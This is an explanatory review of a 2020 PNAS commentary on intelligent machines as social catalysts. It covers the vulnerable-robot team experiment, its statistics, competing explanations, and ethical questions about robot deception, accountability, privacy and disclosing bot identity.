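# Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon on Intelligent Machines as Social Catalysts

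## The paper and the robot experiment behind it

*Intelligent machines as social catalysts*, by Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon (2020), is a three-page commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The authors ask whether a machine could be a social catalyst, meaning someone or something that helps a group communicate and work well together. They were responding to an experiment that PNAS had just published, *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, by Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020). They ran no study of their own. In the experiment, a small humanoid robot played a team game with three people. When the robot admitted mistakes, told personal stories and made jokes, the people talked roughly twice as much as players in the comparison groups. The experiment's results appeared online on 9 March 2020. The commentary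 appeared online on 19 March and in the issue of 7 April.

The abstract on Bonnefon's website describes social catalysts as people with a gift for helping others talk to one another. They keep a team engaged and on task, defuse hostility, and make sure everyone contributes what they can, so that the team does better than the sum of its members. This requires the tact to notice changes of mood, know the unspoken rules of conversation, and recognise when people are saving face for themselves or others. These requirements make the job seem "quintessentially human", in the abstract's words, but the commentary goes on to question that impression.

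Iyad Rahwan, who is from Aleppo, Syria, and has a doctorate from the University of Melbourne, founded and directs the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, according to the biography on his website, *Human × Machine*. Jacob Crandall was an associate professor of computer science at Brigham Young University in Utah in 2020, and his CV lists human-machine cooperation first among his research interests. He, Michael Goodrich and others had developed an algorithm for machines that cooperate and compromise with people, which BYU News described in *Let's make a deal*. Jean-François Bonnefon is a research psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics in France. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's page *Iyad Rahwan* lists two earlier papers on human-machine cooperation by all three.

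### Machine behaviour

The commentary belongs to a research programme called machine behaviour, which uses the methods of the behavioural sciences to study what AI systems do alone, together and among people. Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon had helped to launch the programme a year earlier with *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*. Its 23 authors also included Nicholas Christakis, the Yale sociologist who is the corresponding author of the robot experiment, so the commentary discusses the work of a recent co-author.

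The *Nature* article starts from the complaint that most of the people who study AI systems are the ones who build them. They want to know whether a system does its task, such as classifying accurately or winning a game, and they seldom have training in running experiments on behaviour. Psychologists and biologists have that training but may not understand the algorithms. Reading the code often doesn't solve the problem, because companies keep much of it secret, and even a researcher who has the code may be unable to predict what a system will do in the real world. Rahwan and colleagues therefore wanted scientists to observe machines and experiment on them, much as they do with animals.

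For a framework the article goes to Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, the science of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of any behaviour answers four kinds of question, and each has a counterpart for machines:

- **Mechanism:** what triggers the behaviour, and what produces it, in a given setting. An early trading program bought and sold by simple rules.
- **Development:** how the individual machine came to behave this way, whether through its designers' choices, its training data or its own experience.
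- **Function:** what the behaviour does for the people with a stake in the machine, and so why it spreads or dies out. Developers carry a profitable trading strategy with them from one company to the next.
- **Evolution:** how earlier designs still constrain later ones, as early decisions about microprocessors continue to shape modern computing.

Researchers can study these questions at three scales. The first is a single machine, and the second is a collection of interacting machines, such as the trading algorithms whose interactions have caused sudden market crashes. The third is a hybrid group of people and machines. Rahwan and colleagues considered hybrid groups among the most technically difficult and most important subjects in the field, and they asked for longer-running research on how the arrival of machines changes the way people deal with each other.

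Social catalysts belong at that third scale. A machine in this role affects how the people around it interact with each other, so a researcher who recorded only what people said to the machine would miss most of the effect. In its research report *Humans and Machines*, the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists the possible role of machines as social catalysts among a few fundamental questions for the field, along with human-machine cooperation, the moral hazards of dealing with machines, and the effect of AI on culture.

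### The railway game

Traeger and colleagues recruited 195 people but analysed data from 153, because recordings failed or glitches stopped the game for the rest. The 153 formed 51 groups of three, and most participants (73%) hardly knew the others in their group. Each group played with a NAO, a humanoid robot made by Softbank Robotics.

The game ran on tablets and lasted 30 rounds. In each round, all four players, including the robot, had to lay eight pieces of track along the shortest route. If any player failed, the team lost the round. The researchers had already used this game in a smaller study, *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, by Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018), which describes it more fully. In that study, each round lasted 40 seconds and was followed by a 15-second pause. Players learned privately whether their own track was complete, and then everyone's screen showed only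 the team's result. After a lost round, someone therefore knew they were to blame and could admit it or keep quiet.

The researchers decided in advance who would fail and when. The software withheld pieces that a player needed, so that every player, including the robot, failed twice over the 30 rounds. In the 2018 study the experimenters also made failure more embarrassing. They told participants that the game was designed for children, who played it easily, and pointed to a fake board of high scores that no team could get onto.

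Accounts differ on how much the players believed that their failures were real. According to Traeger and colleagues, participants did not see their failures as accidents and felt responsible for them. Sebo and colleagues report that most of their players half suspected the game was rigged, though they kept discussing strategy and trying to work out who had made the mistake. Random assignment should have spread such doubts evenly across the groups, so the doubts are unlikely to explain a difference between conditions. But they do make the embarrassment milder than that of a real failure in front of colleagues.

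The researchers varied the robot's remark at the end of each round. In one condition it made a vulnerable statement, their term for a remark that admits a mistake, tells a personal story or makes a joke. After losing a round the robot would say, "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round," and add that robots make mistakes too. After a win it might recall the season in which its soccer team went undefeated. One joke, which the researchers say they meant to be corny, was "Why is the railroad angry? Because people are always crossing it!" In the neutral condition the robot gave facts about the game, such as the number of rounds played and the percentage won, and never acknowledged its errors. In the silent condition it said nothing when the round ended.

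The vulnerable and neutral remarks were about the same length, so any difference between those two conditions should come from what the robot said, not how long it spoke. To check that the remarks came across as intended, the researchers showed 210 people online pairs of them, one of each kind, and asked which sounded more vulnerable. The judges chose the intended one by nearly three to one. The robot delivered lines that the researchers had written beforehand and did not need to sense anyone's mood, so it fell far short of the tact that the commentary describes. Because every group in the vulnerable condition heard apologies, stories and jokes together, the experiment cannot show which of them had the effect.

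### Who talked, and to whom

The researchers transcribed everything that the participants said and timed it. Their main results, in seconds, were these:

| Robot's end-of-round remark | Average talk per person (standard deviation) | Total talk to human teammates | Total talk to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 253.60 (184.41) | 10,703 | 1,441 |
| Neutral | 124.23 (78.78) | 4,993 | 616 |
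| Silent | 119.86 (148.17) | 4,984 | 336 |

At the pace of the 2018 study, 30 rounds take 27 to 28 minutes. A typical participant in the comparison groups therefore spoke for about two minutes, and one with the vulnerable robot spoke for a little over four. The groups were quiet, and in one of the 51 nobody spoke. Speaking time varied widely between people within each condition, as the large standard deviations show.

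One talkative player can draw out the other two at the table, so Traeger and colleagues used a multilevel model, a form of regression that treats participants as members of groups. They also adjusted for age, gender, extraversion and how well the players knew each other. After adjustment, people with the vulnerable robot spoke for 140.68 seconds more than people with the neutral one (P = 0.001) and 124.52 seconds more than people with the silent one (P = 0.004). Speaking time did not differ detectably between the silent condition and the neutral one, in which the robot only recited statistics (P = 0.70).

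Most of the extra talk was directed at other people. When participants spoke to a particular teammate, 88% of that speech was to a human in the vulnerable condition, compared with 89% in the neutral condition. Talk to humans and talk to the robot each slightly more than doubled, so the robot's share barely changed. The totals in the table depend partly on how many groups each condition had, but the averages per person do not, and they show the same doubling. People with the vulnerable robot also divided their talk more evenly between their two human teammates than people with a silent robot did.

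The evidence that the effect built up during the game is weaker. Talk increased faster over the rounds with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one (P = 0.03), by about 0.13 seconds per round, or nearly four seconds by the end. The researchers attribute this growth to responses, meaning remarks that answer what someone has just said rather than open a new thought. Participants with the vulnerable robot averaged 3.99 seconds of responses to other people per round, compared with 1.72 seconds with the neutral robot, and this gap also widened during the game (P = 0.04).

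Neither kind of growth differed significantly from growth in the silent condition (P = 0.27 for both). Strangers may therefore loosen up as a game proceeds without a robot's help, and a robot that keeps reading out the score may hold them back. One participant in the 2018 study wrote that the neutral robot's running count of rounds and mistakes "really stressed me out". But growth did not differ significantly between the silent and neutral conditions either, so the data do not show which explanation is right. The evidence that talk doubled overall is stronger, because the difference holds against both comparison groups.

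### How the groups felt, and how they scored

After the game, the participants wrote comments about their groups, and two coders sorted these by whether they described the group as quiet, positive, supportive or fun. People who played with the vulnerable robot were more likely to call their group positive than people with the neutral robot (P = 0.04) or the silent one (P = 0.01). They were also more likely to call it fun (P = 0.03 and P = 0.02). They described it as less quiet than people with the neutral robot did (P = 0.03), but the difference from the silent condition was not significant. The three conditions did not differ on supportiveness.

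These results are weaker than those for talking time. The researchers made twelve comparisons between conditions, and with that many tests a few P values just below 0.05 can occur by chance. None of the twelve would pass a strict Bonferroni correction, which would require a P value below about 0.004. The pattern is still plausible because it agrees with how much people talked in the recordings.

In the 2018 study, Sebo and colleagues found almost no difference in psychological safety, much as there was no difference in supportiveness. Psychological safety is the belief that members of a team can take risks and admit errors without being judged for it. The researchers had based the robot's remarks on this idea, but scores on a standard questionnaire were 5.62 out of 7 with a vulnerable robot and 5.53 with a neutral one. They suggest that the questionnaire, written for established teams at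 work, may not suit groups of strangers well. Three of sixteen behaviours did differ significantly, each with a P value of about 0.04. With the vulnerable robot, players who had just failed explained their mistake 71% of the time, against 51% with the neutral robot, and there was more consoling and shared laughter.

This extra talk could not improve a team's score, because the researchers had fixed the score. In the 2018 study, Sebo and colleagues had every team win exactly 22 of its 30 rounds so that all groups would go through the same number of tense moments. The 2020 experiment also gave each of the four players two failures, and one of the neutral robot's lines matches the 2018 schedule exactly. After 17 rounds, the robot put the team's success rate at 76%, which is 13 rounds out of 17.

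The experiment therefore bears on only part of the commentary's idea of a social catalyst. It shows that a machine can get people to talk to each other, but not whether a team with such a machine does better than the sum of its members. Sebo and colleagues thought it might, because research on human teams has linked psychological safety to learning and, through learning, to performance. They suggested studying team performance in later work.

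## Why a socially clumsy robot might get people talking

Some people are already very good social catalysts, but Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon give reasons to use a machine instead, one being that no suitable person may be available. They also raise privacy. A human facilitator hears everything the group says, which may matter to a family in a dispute or a team discussing an absent colleague. With a machine, the group could talk without a facilitator listening, but the machine would need a microphone, and the group would have to trust whoever controlled the recordings.

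Malte Jung of Cornell University, a co-author of the robot experiment, told Scientific American that technology could "support teams by acting on their social dynamics", not just reduce employees' workload. In the same article, Margaret Traeger advised developers of robots and online agents to consider how their designs will affect the way people interact with each other, advice which also applies to products that aren't intended as social catalysts.

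### The puzzle and the two proposed answers

The robot succeeded with techniques that most people would consider poor in a person, such as, in the commentary's example, constantly telling bad jokes and invented anecdotes. The robot told bad jokes and made up a story about its soccer team's undefeated season. A year before the commentary, Christakis called the robot "clumsy" and "confessional" in The Atlantic (2019). Christakis also wrote that it helped the groups perform better, but the researchers had fixed every team's score, so the improvement can only have been in how the players communicated.

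Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon propose that the robot may have done well because it was clumsy, and they call this speculation. They suggest two mechanisms.

The first possible explanation concerns saving face, which means protecting one's own or another person's social standing in a conversation. When a colleague's joke falls flat, the others usually feel they have to laugh politely or change the subject, which takes their attention away from the task and from each other. They don't have to save face for a robot, so they can groan at its joke or ignore it and carry on.

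The second mechanism is that the robot's crude remarks lower the standard for what others can say. Shy people often keep quiet for fear of sounding dull or foolish. After the robot's joke about the angry railroad, almost anything will sound acceptable by comparison, so they may risk speaking.

The argument depends on both mechanisms. If nobody has to save the robot's face, that explains why its bad jokes did no harm, but not why people talked twice as much. The low bar could explain the extra talk, but a person could also set a low bar by telling bad jokes. A machine might do better than a person because it can lower the standard of conversation without making the others look after its feelings.

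### Do people save a machine's face?

People are more polite to machines than the first mechanism assumes. Robohub's *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators and social influencers* describes an experiment in which people worked on a computer and then answered questions about it, either on the same computer or on a second one across the room. Those who answered on the second computer were far more critical of the first. The participants seemed reluctant to criticise the machine "to its face". The result helped to establish "computers as social actors", a line of research on how people apply social habits to machines.

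This doesn't refute the commentary, because people may still be less polite to computers than to each other. People generally put more effort into a conversation when they believe their partner is human. The computer experiment is compatible with a more modest version of the mechanism, in which a robot's embarrassment bothers its teammates less than a person's would.

The railway game doesn't show how much less. Players with the vulnerable robot spoke to it for more than twice as long as players with the neutral robot spoke to theirs. Some of that speech may have been reassurance, which would count against the mechanism, and some may have been teasing, which would count for it. Traeger and colleagues separated responses from new comments, but the results in their main text don't distinguish consoling the robot from making fun of it.

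People also want to avoid embarrassing themselves, and a machine may make that easier. According to the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, Gale Lucas and Jonathan Gratch had found that people confessed more when they talked one-on-one with a virtual agent acting as a therapist. But in a later study of teams that both contributed to, members were less likely to engage with a virtual agent when conflict arose, and less likely to listen to its input.

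That second result suggests a drawback of the face-saving mechanism. If a group can ignore a machine's bad joke without being rude, it can also ignore the machine's attempt to calm an argument. Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon include defusing hostility among a social catalyst's tasks, but the railway game hardly tested this because it had only two mild failures per player.

### Did the quiet people gain most?

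If crude remarks particularly encourage shy people, the quieter members of a group should gain more than the talkative ones, and the conversation should become more even. Traeger and colleagues measured evenness with two scores that they call measures of equality, although 0 means perfect equality and higher scores mean less of it.

The first measure is about talking time. In a group of three, an equal share of the talk is one third, and a player's score depends on how far that player's share is from it:

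score = 3/2 × |player's share of the talk − 1/3|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. Multiplying by 3/2 makes the highest possible score 1, for a player who does all the talking. If three players speak for 120, 60 and 60 seconds, their shares are one half, one quarter and one quarter, and their scores are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

The second measure shows whether a player favoured one human teammate over the other when talking. It is the difference between the time spent addressing each teammate, divided by the total time spent addressing both. A player who addressed one teammate for 30 seconds and the other for 10 would score 20/40, or 0.5.

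The average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, were these:

| Robot's end-of-round remark | Talking time | Talking partners |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.26) |
| Neutral | 0.14 (0.11) | 0.43 (0.29) |
| Silent | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.34) |

A group whose members spoke for 114, 63 and 63 seconds would average about 0.14 on talking time, and one whose members spoke for 140, 50 and 50 seconds would average 0.25. On talking partners, a score of 0.38 means giving one teammate 69% of one's attention, and 0.57 means giving them about 79%.

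Groups with the vulnerable robot spread both talking time (P = 0.0004) and talking partners (P = 0.01) more evenly than groups with the silent robot. They did not differ significantly from groups with the neutral robot on either measure (P = 0.88 and P = 0.16). Talking time was also more even with the neutral robot than with the silent one (P = 0.001), even though people in those groups talked for about the same time overall. A robot that spoke at all was therefore enough to make talking time more even, but only the vulnerable robot was associated with more talk. Traeger and colleagues similarly suggest that the mere presence of a robot that communicates may help make conversation more even.

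This only partly fits the low-bar account. The talking-time score depends on each player's share of the talk, so it stays the same if everyone talks twice as much. If a group went from 60, 30 and 30 seconds to 120, 60 and 60, its scores would not change. If the robot had mainly encouraged the quiet players, the same total might have been split 100, 70 and 70, and the scores would have halved. The averages look much more like the first case. The vulnerable robot seems to have increased everyone's talk roughly in proportion, so a low bar would have to encourage talkative people as well as shy ones.

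This point is tentative. With 51 groups split between three conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in evenness, and the talking-partners averages slightly favour the vulnerable robot. The scores for the silent condition may also exaggerate its unevenness, because some of its groups probably said very little. In a group that speaks for only ten seconds, one person can do most of the talking with a single remark.

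The measures also give little information about who was shy. A player with half the talk and a player with a sixth of it both score 0.25, since each is one sixth away from an equal share. The researchers also had to leave out the people who matter most for the low-bar account. The talking-time analysis excludes the one group that never spoke, and the analysis of talking partners excludes nine participants who said nothing or addressed nothing to a particular teammate.

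A better test would use the players' personalities. Traeger and colleagues asked each participant six yes-or-no questions about extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing, and scored the answers from 0 to 6. They adjusted for extraversion, which accounts for outgoing people tending to talk more but doesn't show whether the robot helped reserved people more than outgoing ones. Showing that would require separate estimates of the robot's effect at different levels of extraversion, which their main text doesn't report.

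Other researchers could try it, because the team posted its data and analysis scripts on the website of Yale's Human Nature Lab. But they would have to allow for the fact that the team asked the questions after the game, to avoid influencing how people played. Someone who had just spent half an hour chatting might have given more outgoing answers than usual.

### Other explanations

The neutral robot is a further problem for the commentary's argument. It recited statistics about the game, which is hardly skilful conversation. People didn't have to spare it embarrassment either, and its remarks were just as easy to improve on. Yet people with the neutral robot talked no more than people with the silent one. If clumsiness helped, it must have been the clumsiness of a robot that tried to be sociable and did it badly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of trying from the effect of doing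 it badly, because the vulnerable robot always did both.

Several explanations depend on the robot's attempt to be sociable rather than on its clumsiness. Traeger and colleagues think the robot's vulnerable remarks probably made people more comfortable talking to their group. They chose the remarks with reference to research on human conversation, which found that personal disclosures increase solidarity and that humour relieves tension but is socially risky, because a joke can fail. On this view, the robot's remarks worked for much the same reasons as a person's would, and better jokes might have worked better.

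A related possibility is that when one person admits something, others often feel free, or even obliged, to do the same. The smaller 2018 study by Sebo and colleagues gives this some support, because players who had just failed were more likely to explain their mistake if they had a vulnerable robot. The low-bar account predicts the same behaviour, but it also predicts that a more eloquent robot should draw people out less, because it would set a higher standard. If people were instead responding to one disclosure with another, a well-told story should work at least as well as a clumsy one.

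People may also like robots that make mistakes. Psychologists call the human version of this the pratfall effect. A very competent person can become more attractive after a blunder, perhaps because it makes them seem less distant. In *To Err is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues tested the idea with a NAO, the same kind of robot as in the railway game. The robot, controlled throughout by a hidden researcher, interviewed each participant and then gave them building tasks with LEGO bricks. It made no errors with some participants and eight with others. Four of the errors were technical failures, and four broke the expected course of a conversation.

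Participants liked the faulty robot significantly better, but they did not rate it as significantly more humanlike or significantly less intelligent. The humanlikeness result counts against the idea that errors make a robot appealing by making it seem human. Participants often reacted to the errors by laughing or by looking back and forth between the robot and an object. Each person met the robot alone, so the experiment shows that errors can make a robot more likeable, but not that they make people talk to each other.

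In the railway game, the robot made errors in every condition, so errors alone cannot explain the difference between conditions. The conditions also differed in whether the robot admitted them, which may well have mattered. Mirnig and colleagues describe an online survey by Lee and others in which people judged a service robot that had made a mistake. When the robot apologised, they saw it as more competent, liked it more and felt closer to it. But the robot in the railway game lost only two of the 30 rounds for its team, so it had few failures to apologise for, and most of its remarks must have been about something else.

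A robot can also be likeable without being useful. Mirnig and colleagues cite an experiment by Ragni and others in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed themselves more when the robot made errors but did significantly worse at the tasks. A social catalyst is supposed to improve a team's performance, so a robot that is amusing but distracting would fail at part of the job.

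### The missing human, and later studies

Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon compare the clumsy robot with an imagined human teammate whose bad jokes would annoy everyone, but the railway game experiment compared it only with other robots. A person who read out the same apologies, stories and jokes might have done worse than the robot, as they suppose, or just as well. Adding that person to the experiment would test the face-saving mechanism directly, and a robot with good jokes could be added to test the low-bar explanation.

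An experiment with autistic children comes closer to the first of these comparisons. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, the children took turns with a small dinosaur robot, an adult and a computer game while another adult sat in the room. With the robot, they talked more overall and directed more of their speech to the adult in the room. This suggests that a robot can sometimes draw out more conversation between people than a human partner does. But the robot was a toy dinosaur that didn't tell bad jokes, and its novelty may have given the children something to talk about. The result may not apply to three adults around a table.

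Sarah Sebo, who worked on both railway-game studies, later co-authored *Ice-Breaking Technology* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which found that both robots and computers can help strangers connect in person. UChicago CS's *UChicago, Stanford Researchers Explore How Robots and Computers Can Help Strangers Have Meaningful In-Person Conversations* suggests that a digital screen already installed in a waiting room, subway or airport could give people the little help they need to start talking. The 2023 study did not repeat the railway game, but it makes another explanation more plausible. Strangers may mostly need something to start them off, and a screen can do that without having any social standing to lose.

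A machine in the group can also have the opposite effect. The blogger Scott Graffius describes a laboratory study in which 80 undergraduates worked in newly formed teams, by text chat, on an 18-minute task. An AI teammate that wrote a lot with little substance made the human members less responsive to each other. Graffius warns against generalising from one limited AI persona in one short session, and the same warning applies to the railway game, which lasted only about ten minutes longer. Still, people in that game responded to each other more when they played with the vulnerable robot, which made one short remark at the end of each round and left them plenty of time to talk. How often a machine speaks may therefore matter as much as how well it speaks.

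## Humanlike machines and deliberately limited ones

The builder of a social catalyst could copy a gifted human facilitator as closely as possible, or could deliberately make a machine with fewer social skills than a person. Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon make a case for the limited machine. They argue that its clumsiness may help a group to talk, and that a close copy of a human facilitator would be difficult to build and would raise ethical problems even if it worked.

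### The difficulty of copying a person

The commentary argues that a machine imitating people would need something like theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel. A human facilitator uses this ability when someone in a meeting goes quiet, because the right response depends on whether the person is bored, offended or waiting for a chance to speak. A machine that imitates people would also risk the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a machine that is almost humanlike. The roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed the idea in 1970, thought people are comfortable with a plainly mechanical robot and would also be comfortable with a perfect copy of a person.

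Giving a machine theory of mind might itself make it uncanny. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people found mind-reading robots eerie. Those robots had more insight than any person, so people might not react the same way to a machine with ordinary tact.

The technical obstacle has shrunk since 2020, at least in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a language model, then decide which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked it much less often without those instructions.

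In this test, which researchers call a three-party test, each judge ran two separate chats rather than one group conversation, so the model never had to detect one person talking over another. Passing for human for five minutes is also a different skill from helping a group work well.

Machines had begun to pass as human in speech even earlier. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) discusses Google Duplex, an automated assistant that booked restaurant tables and appointments by phone. Its speech included "ums" and "ahs", and the researchers thought it had crossed the uncanny valley. But a booking call has one listener and a narrow purpose. A robot at a table with three people has to follow who is speaking to whom and judge whether a pause is a chance to speak, with its face and body always in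 view.

A social machine doesn't need a human form. *Social Robots and Society* gives the example of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and that some people find soothing. Imitation also doesn't have to be either perfect or crude. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) describes several dimensions on which systems that imitate people can vary. For example, a robot could speak fluently but have an obviously mechanical voice and body, which would avoid some of the uncanny valley's risks without requiring the robot to tell bad jokes.

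### Is a joking robot already deceptive?

As imitating humans becomes easier, the commentary's case depends more on its ethical arguments. Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon worry that a humanlike machine may deceive people, make it unclear who is accountable for its behaviour, and create privacy problems.

Critics saw an obvious kind of deception in Duplex, because the person answering the phone might not realise that the caller was a machine. Nobody could mistake the railway robot, a small plastic device on a table, for a person, but it still made false statements. It had never had an undefeated soccer season, and presumably it was not sorry when it apologised. Coggins (2025) argues in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)* that robots have no experiences and therefore no true life stories to share. If so, every personal story a robot tells is invented, and a crude machine may be no more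 honest than a polished one.

The best reply is that everyone in the room knows it is a robot. Deceiving people means giving them a false belief, and probably no player went home believing that the robot had played soccer, just as an audience doesn't believe that a ventriloquist's dummy had a childhood.

This reply works better for stories than for feelings. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, warns that even clearly labelled AI systems can lead people to believe there is a sentient mind behind the machine. In the experiment that The Conversation describes, the people who avoided criticising a computer "to its face" knew it was a computer. But their politeness may have been habit, and it doesn't prove they thought the computer had feelings.

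Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which participants judged three kinds of robot deception. They disapproved most of a housecleaning robot with an undisclosed camera and least of a robot that lied to a patient to spare them pain. A robot that pretended to feel pain fell between the two, perhaps because the pretence seemed manipulative.

By that standard the soccer story is minor, but it would be much worse for a robot to claim to be hurt whenever the team ignored it. The distinction isn't sharp, because Traeger and colleagues also chose the railway robot's remarks to influence how people behaved. In a useful experiment, researchers would tell players beforehand that the robot's stories were invented. If the players talked just as much, the effect would not depend on fooling anyone.

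### Accountability and privacy

The robot's apologies also illustrate the concern about accountability. It took the blame for lost rounds, but the researchers had decided in advance when it would fail. That did little harm in a game, but if a robot facilitator humiliated someone at work and then apologised, the apology might distract people from the company that designed the robot and the employer that installed it.

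The World Economic Forum's *Human-robot interaction is coming. Are we ready for it?* (2025) discusses accountability for robots that make value judgements and act on them, such as care robots for the elderly. A facilitator that decides who has talked too much would make a small judgement of this kind. A limited machine has an advantage here because anyone can inspect its list of prewritten remarks and ask who wrote them, whereas a language model generates new remarks during the conversation.

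A limited machine may also need less information about the people around it. A robot that tracked a group's mood would have to process everyone's words, and probably their voices and faces too. The railway robot needed none of this to deliver its prepared lines, although the researchers recorded the players for their own analysis.

A further risk is that people may confide in a humanlike machine and forget that a company could be storing what they say. The evidence is mixed. The University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* reports that users trust chatbots enough to disclose highly personal information. But Wright (2021), in *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, summarises an experiment by Sara Kiesler and others in which people disclosed less to a physical robot than to a software agent. A robot's body may therefore make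 people more guarded, which protects their privacy but makes it harder for a social catalyst to draw them out.

People can be willing to use a social robot without being satisfied with its privacy. In a survey reported in *The robot privacy paradox*, Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux (2020) found that respondents worried most about how manufacturers would protect their data, but the benefits they expected from the robots outweighed those worries.

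### What happens when people know

A designer can avoid deception by telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Some of the commentary's authors have studied the drawbacks of doing so, and Rahwan lists the commentary alongside those experiments in *Human-AI Cooperation*. Several of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a common version, each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none.

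In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. Only one, S++, ranked near the top on all six of their measures in short, medium and long games. But when it played with people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

The researchers then added simple messages to S++. S++ chooses from a set of strategies by comparing what each could earn to an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that the algorithm currently treats as achievable. The new version, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), also checks which strategies fit the plan its partner last proposed. It picks a strategy that passes both tests, sends matching messages from a fixed list, and follows the strategy for several rounds. It then updates its aspiration level based on what it earned and chooses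 again.

The team tested S# in three studies with 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three different games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through a screen that hid who or what their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a human player.

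This is good evidence that a machine can cooperate well without anything close to a person's social skills. But players could send only messages from a fixed list, which removed many of the clues that might have distinguished a person from a machine. The screen also hid the partner's identity, so the study could not show whether S# would have done as well if people had known it was a machine.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure using S++, the version without messages. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite. This let them separate the effect of what people were told from the effect of how the partner played.

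Participants cooperated slightly more with the real bots (46% of rounds) than with humans (41%), mostly because cooperation between people declined during the game while cooperation with bots held steady. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. The bot label had no detectable effect in the first round, then reduced cooperation for the rest of the game. Disclosing the bots' identity reduced cooperation with them by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel their advantage. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a transparency–efficiency tradeoff.

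S++ may have made the problem worse. Its aspiration level started at three points, the reward for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people's distrust may have helped make the bot less cooperative, as they expected.

As a simple remedy, the researchers also told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but the advice made little difference to their behavior.

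### When disclosure helps the machine

Later work by Rahwan, Bonnefon and others suggests that the disadvantage of disclosure can disappear with experience. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants. Their conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, gives detailed results for two studies with 675 participants.

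In each round of their game, a player called the selector received ten points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or invest them in one candidate, and the researchers tripled any investment to 30. Each candidate decided how much to give back before knowing whom the selector had chosen. The selector could first ask the candidates a question and read their replies. Players met different partners each round, so a selector could learn about people and bots in general but not build a relationship with one partner.

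The bots, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, were much more generous than people. In the first study, bots offered to return an average of 19.10 points, while the people playing alongside them offered 11.38. Nobody had told the selectors that bots were playing. Selectors who invested chose humans 53% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance, although the bots' replies were about two and a half times as long as the humans'. By the last round, selectors expected human candidates to return 13.69 points, but the humans returned 9.73. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the selectors had attributed the bots' kindness to the humans.

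All participants in the second study were warned that some candidates might be bots. In one condition, icons also showed which candidates were bots. With these icons, selectors who invested favoured people at first, choosing them 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but chose them only 42% of the time in the last five of the ten rounds. The icons also reduced the average amount that selectors lost by not making the most profitable choice, from 3.89 points to 2.68. The evidence for the reversal is fairly modest, because each condition had only 15 groups and both shifts had a P value of 0.038.

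The two games differ in ways that could explain why the penalty lasted in one and reversed in the other. Selectors who saw labels could compare bots with people directly, while a player in the 2019 experiment had only one partner. The GPT-4o bots were also far more generous than the people, while S++ rewarded cooperation but punished prolonged defection. Choosing a generous bot immediately benefited the selector, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma could always gain in the short term by exploiting a cooperative bot.

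Other research finds that people treat machines differently from humans, but not always with suspicion. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, note that people are often less willing to cooperate with AI than with humans and more likely to exploit it. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes research in which people became less trusting and cooperative when they knew an AI was making decisions for someone else, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was.

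Schneier, in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes a study of a number-guessing game in which people played differently against language models because they expected the models to be rational and cooperative. Telling people they are dealing with a machine may therefore bring out whatever they already believe about machines, and those beliefs can change.

Disclosure may do less harm for a social catalyst than in these games, which measured how people treated the machine itself. The railway robot got people talking to each other even though they could all see it was a robot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also suggest that knowing a partner is a bot can sometimes help, for example when giving it negative feedback, because people don't need to help it save face.

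*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* recommends telling people the truth and reducing their bias by other means, such as emotional expressions or signs that the machine belongs to their group. But emotional expressions bring back the problem of false feelings, so they may replace one deception with another.

### Consent and the law

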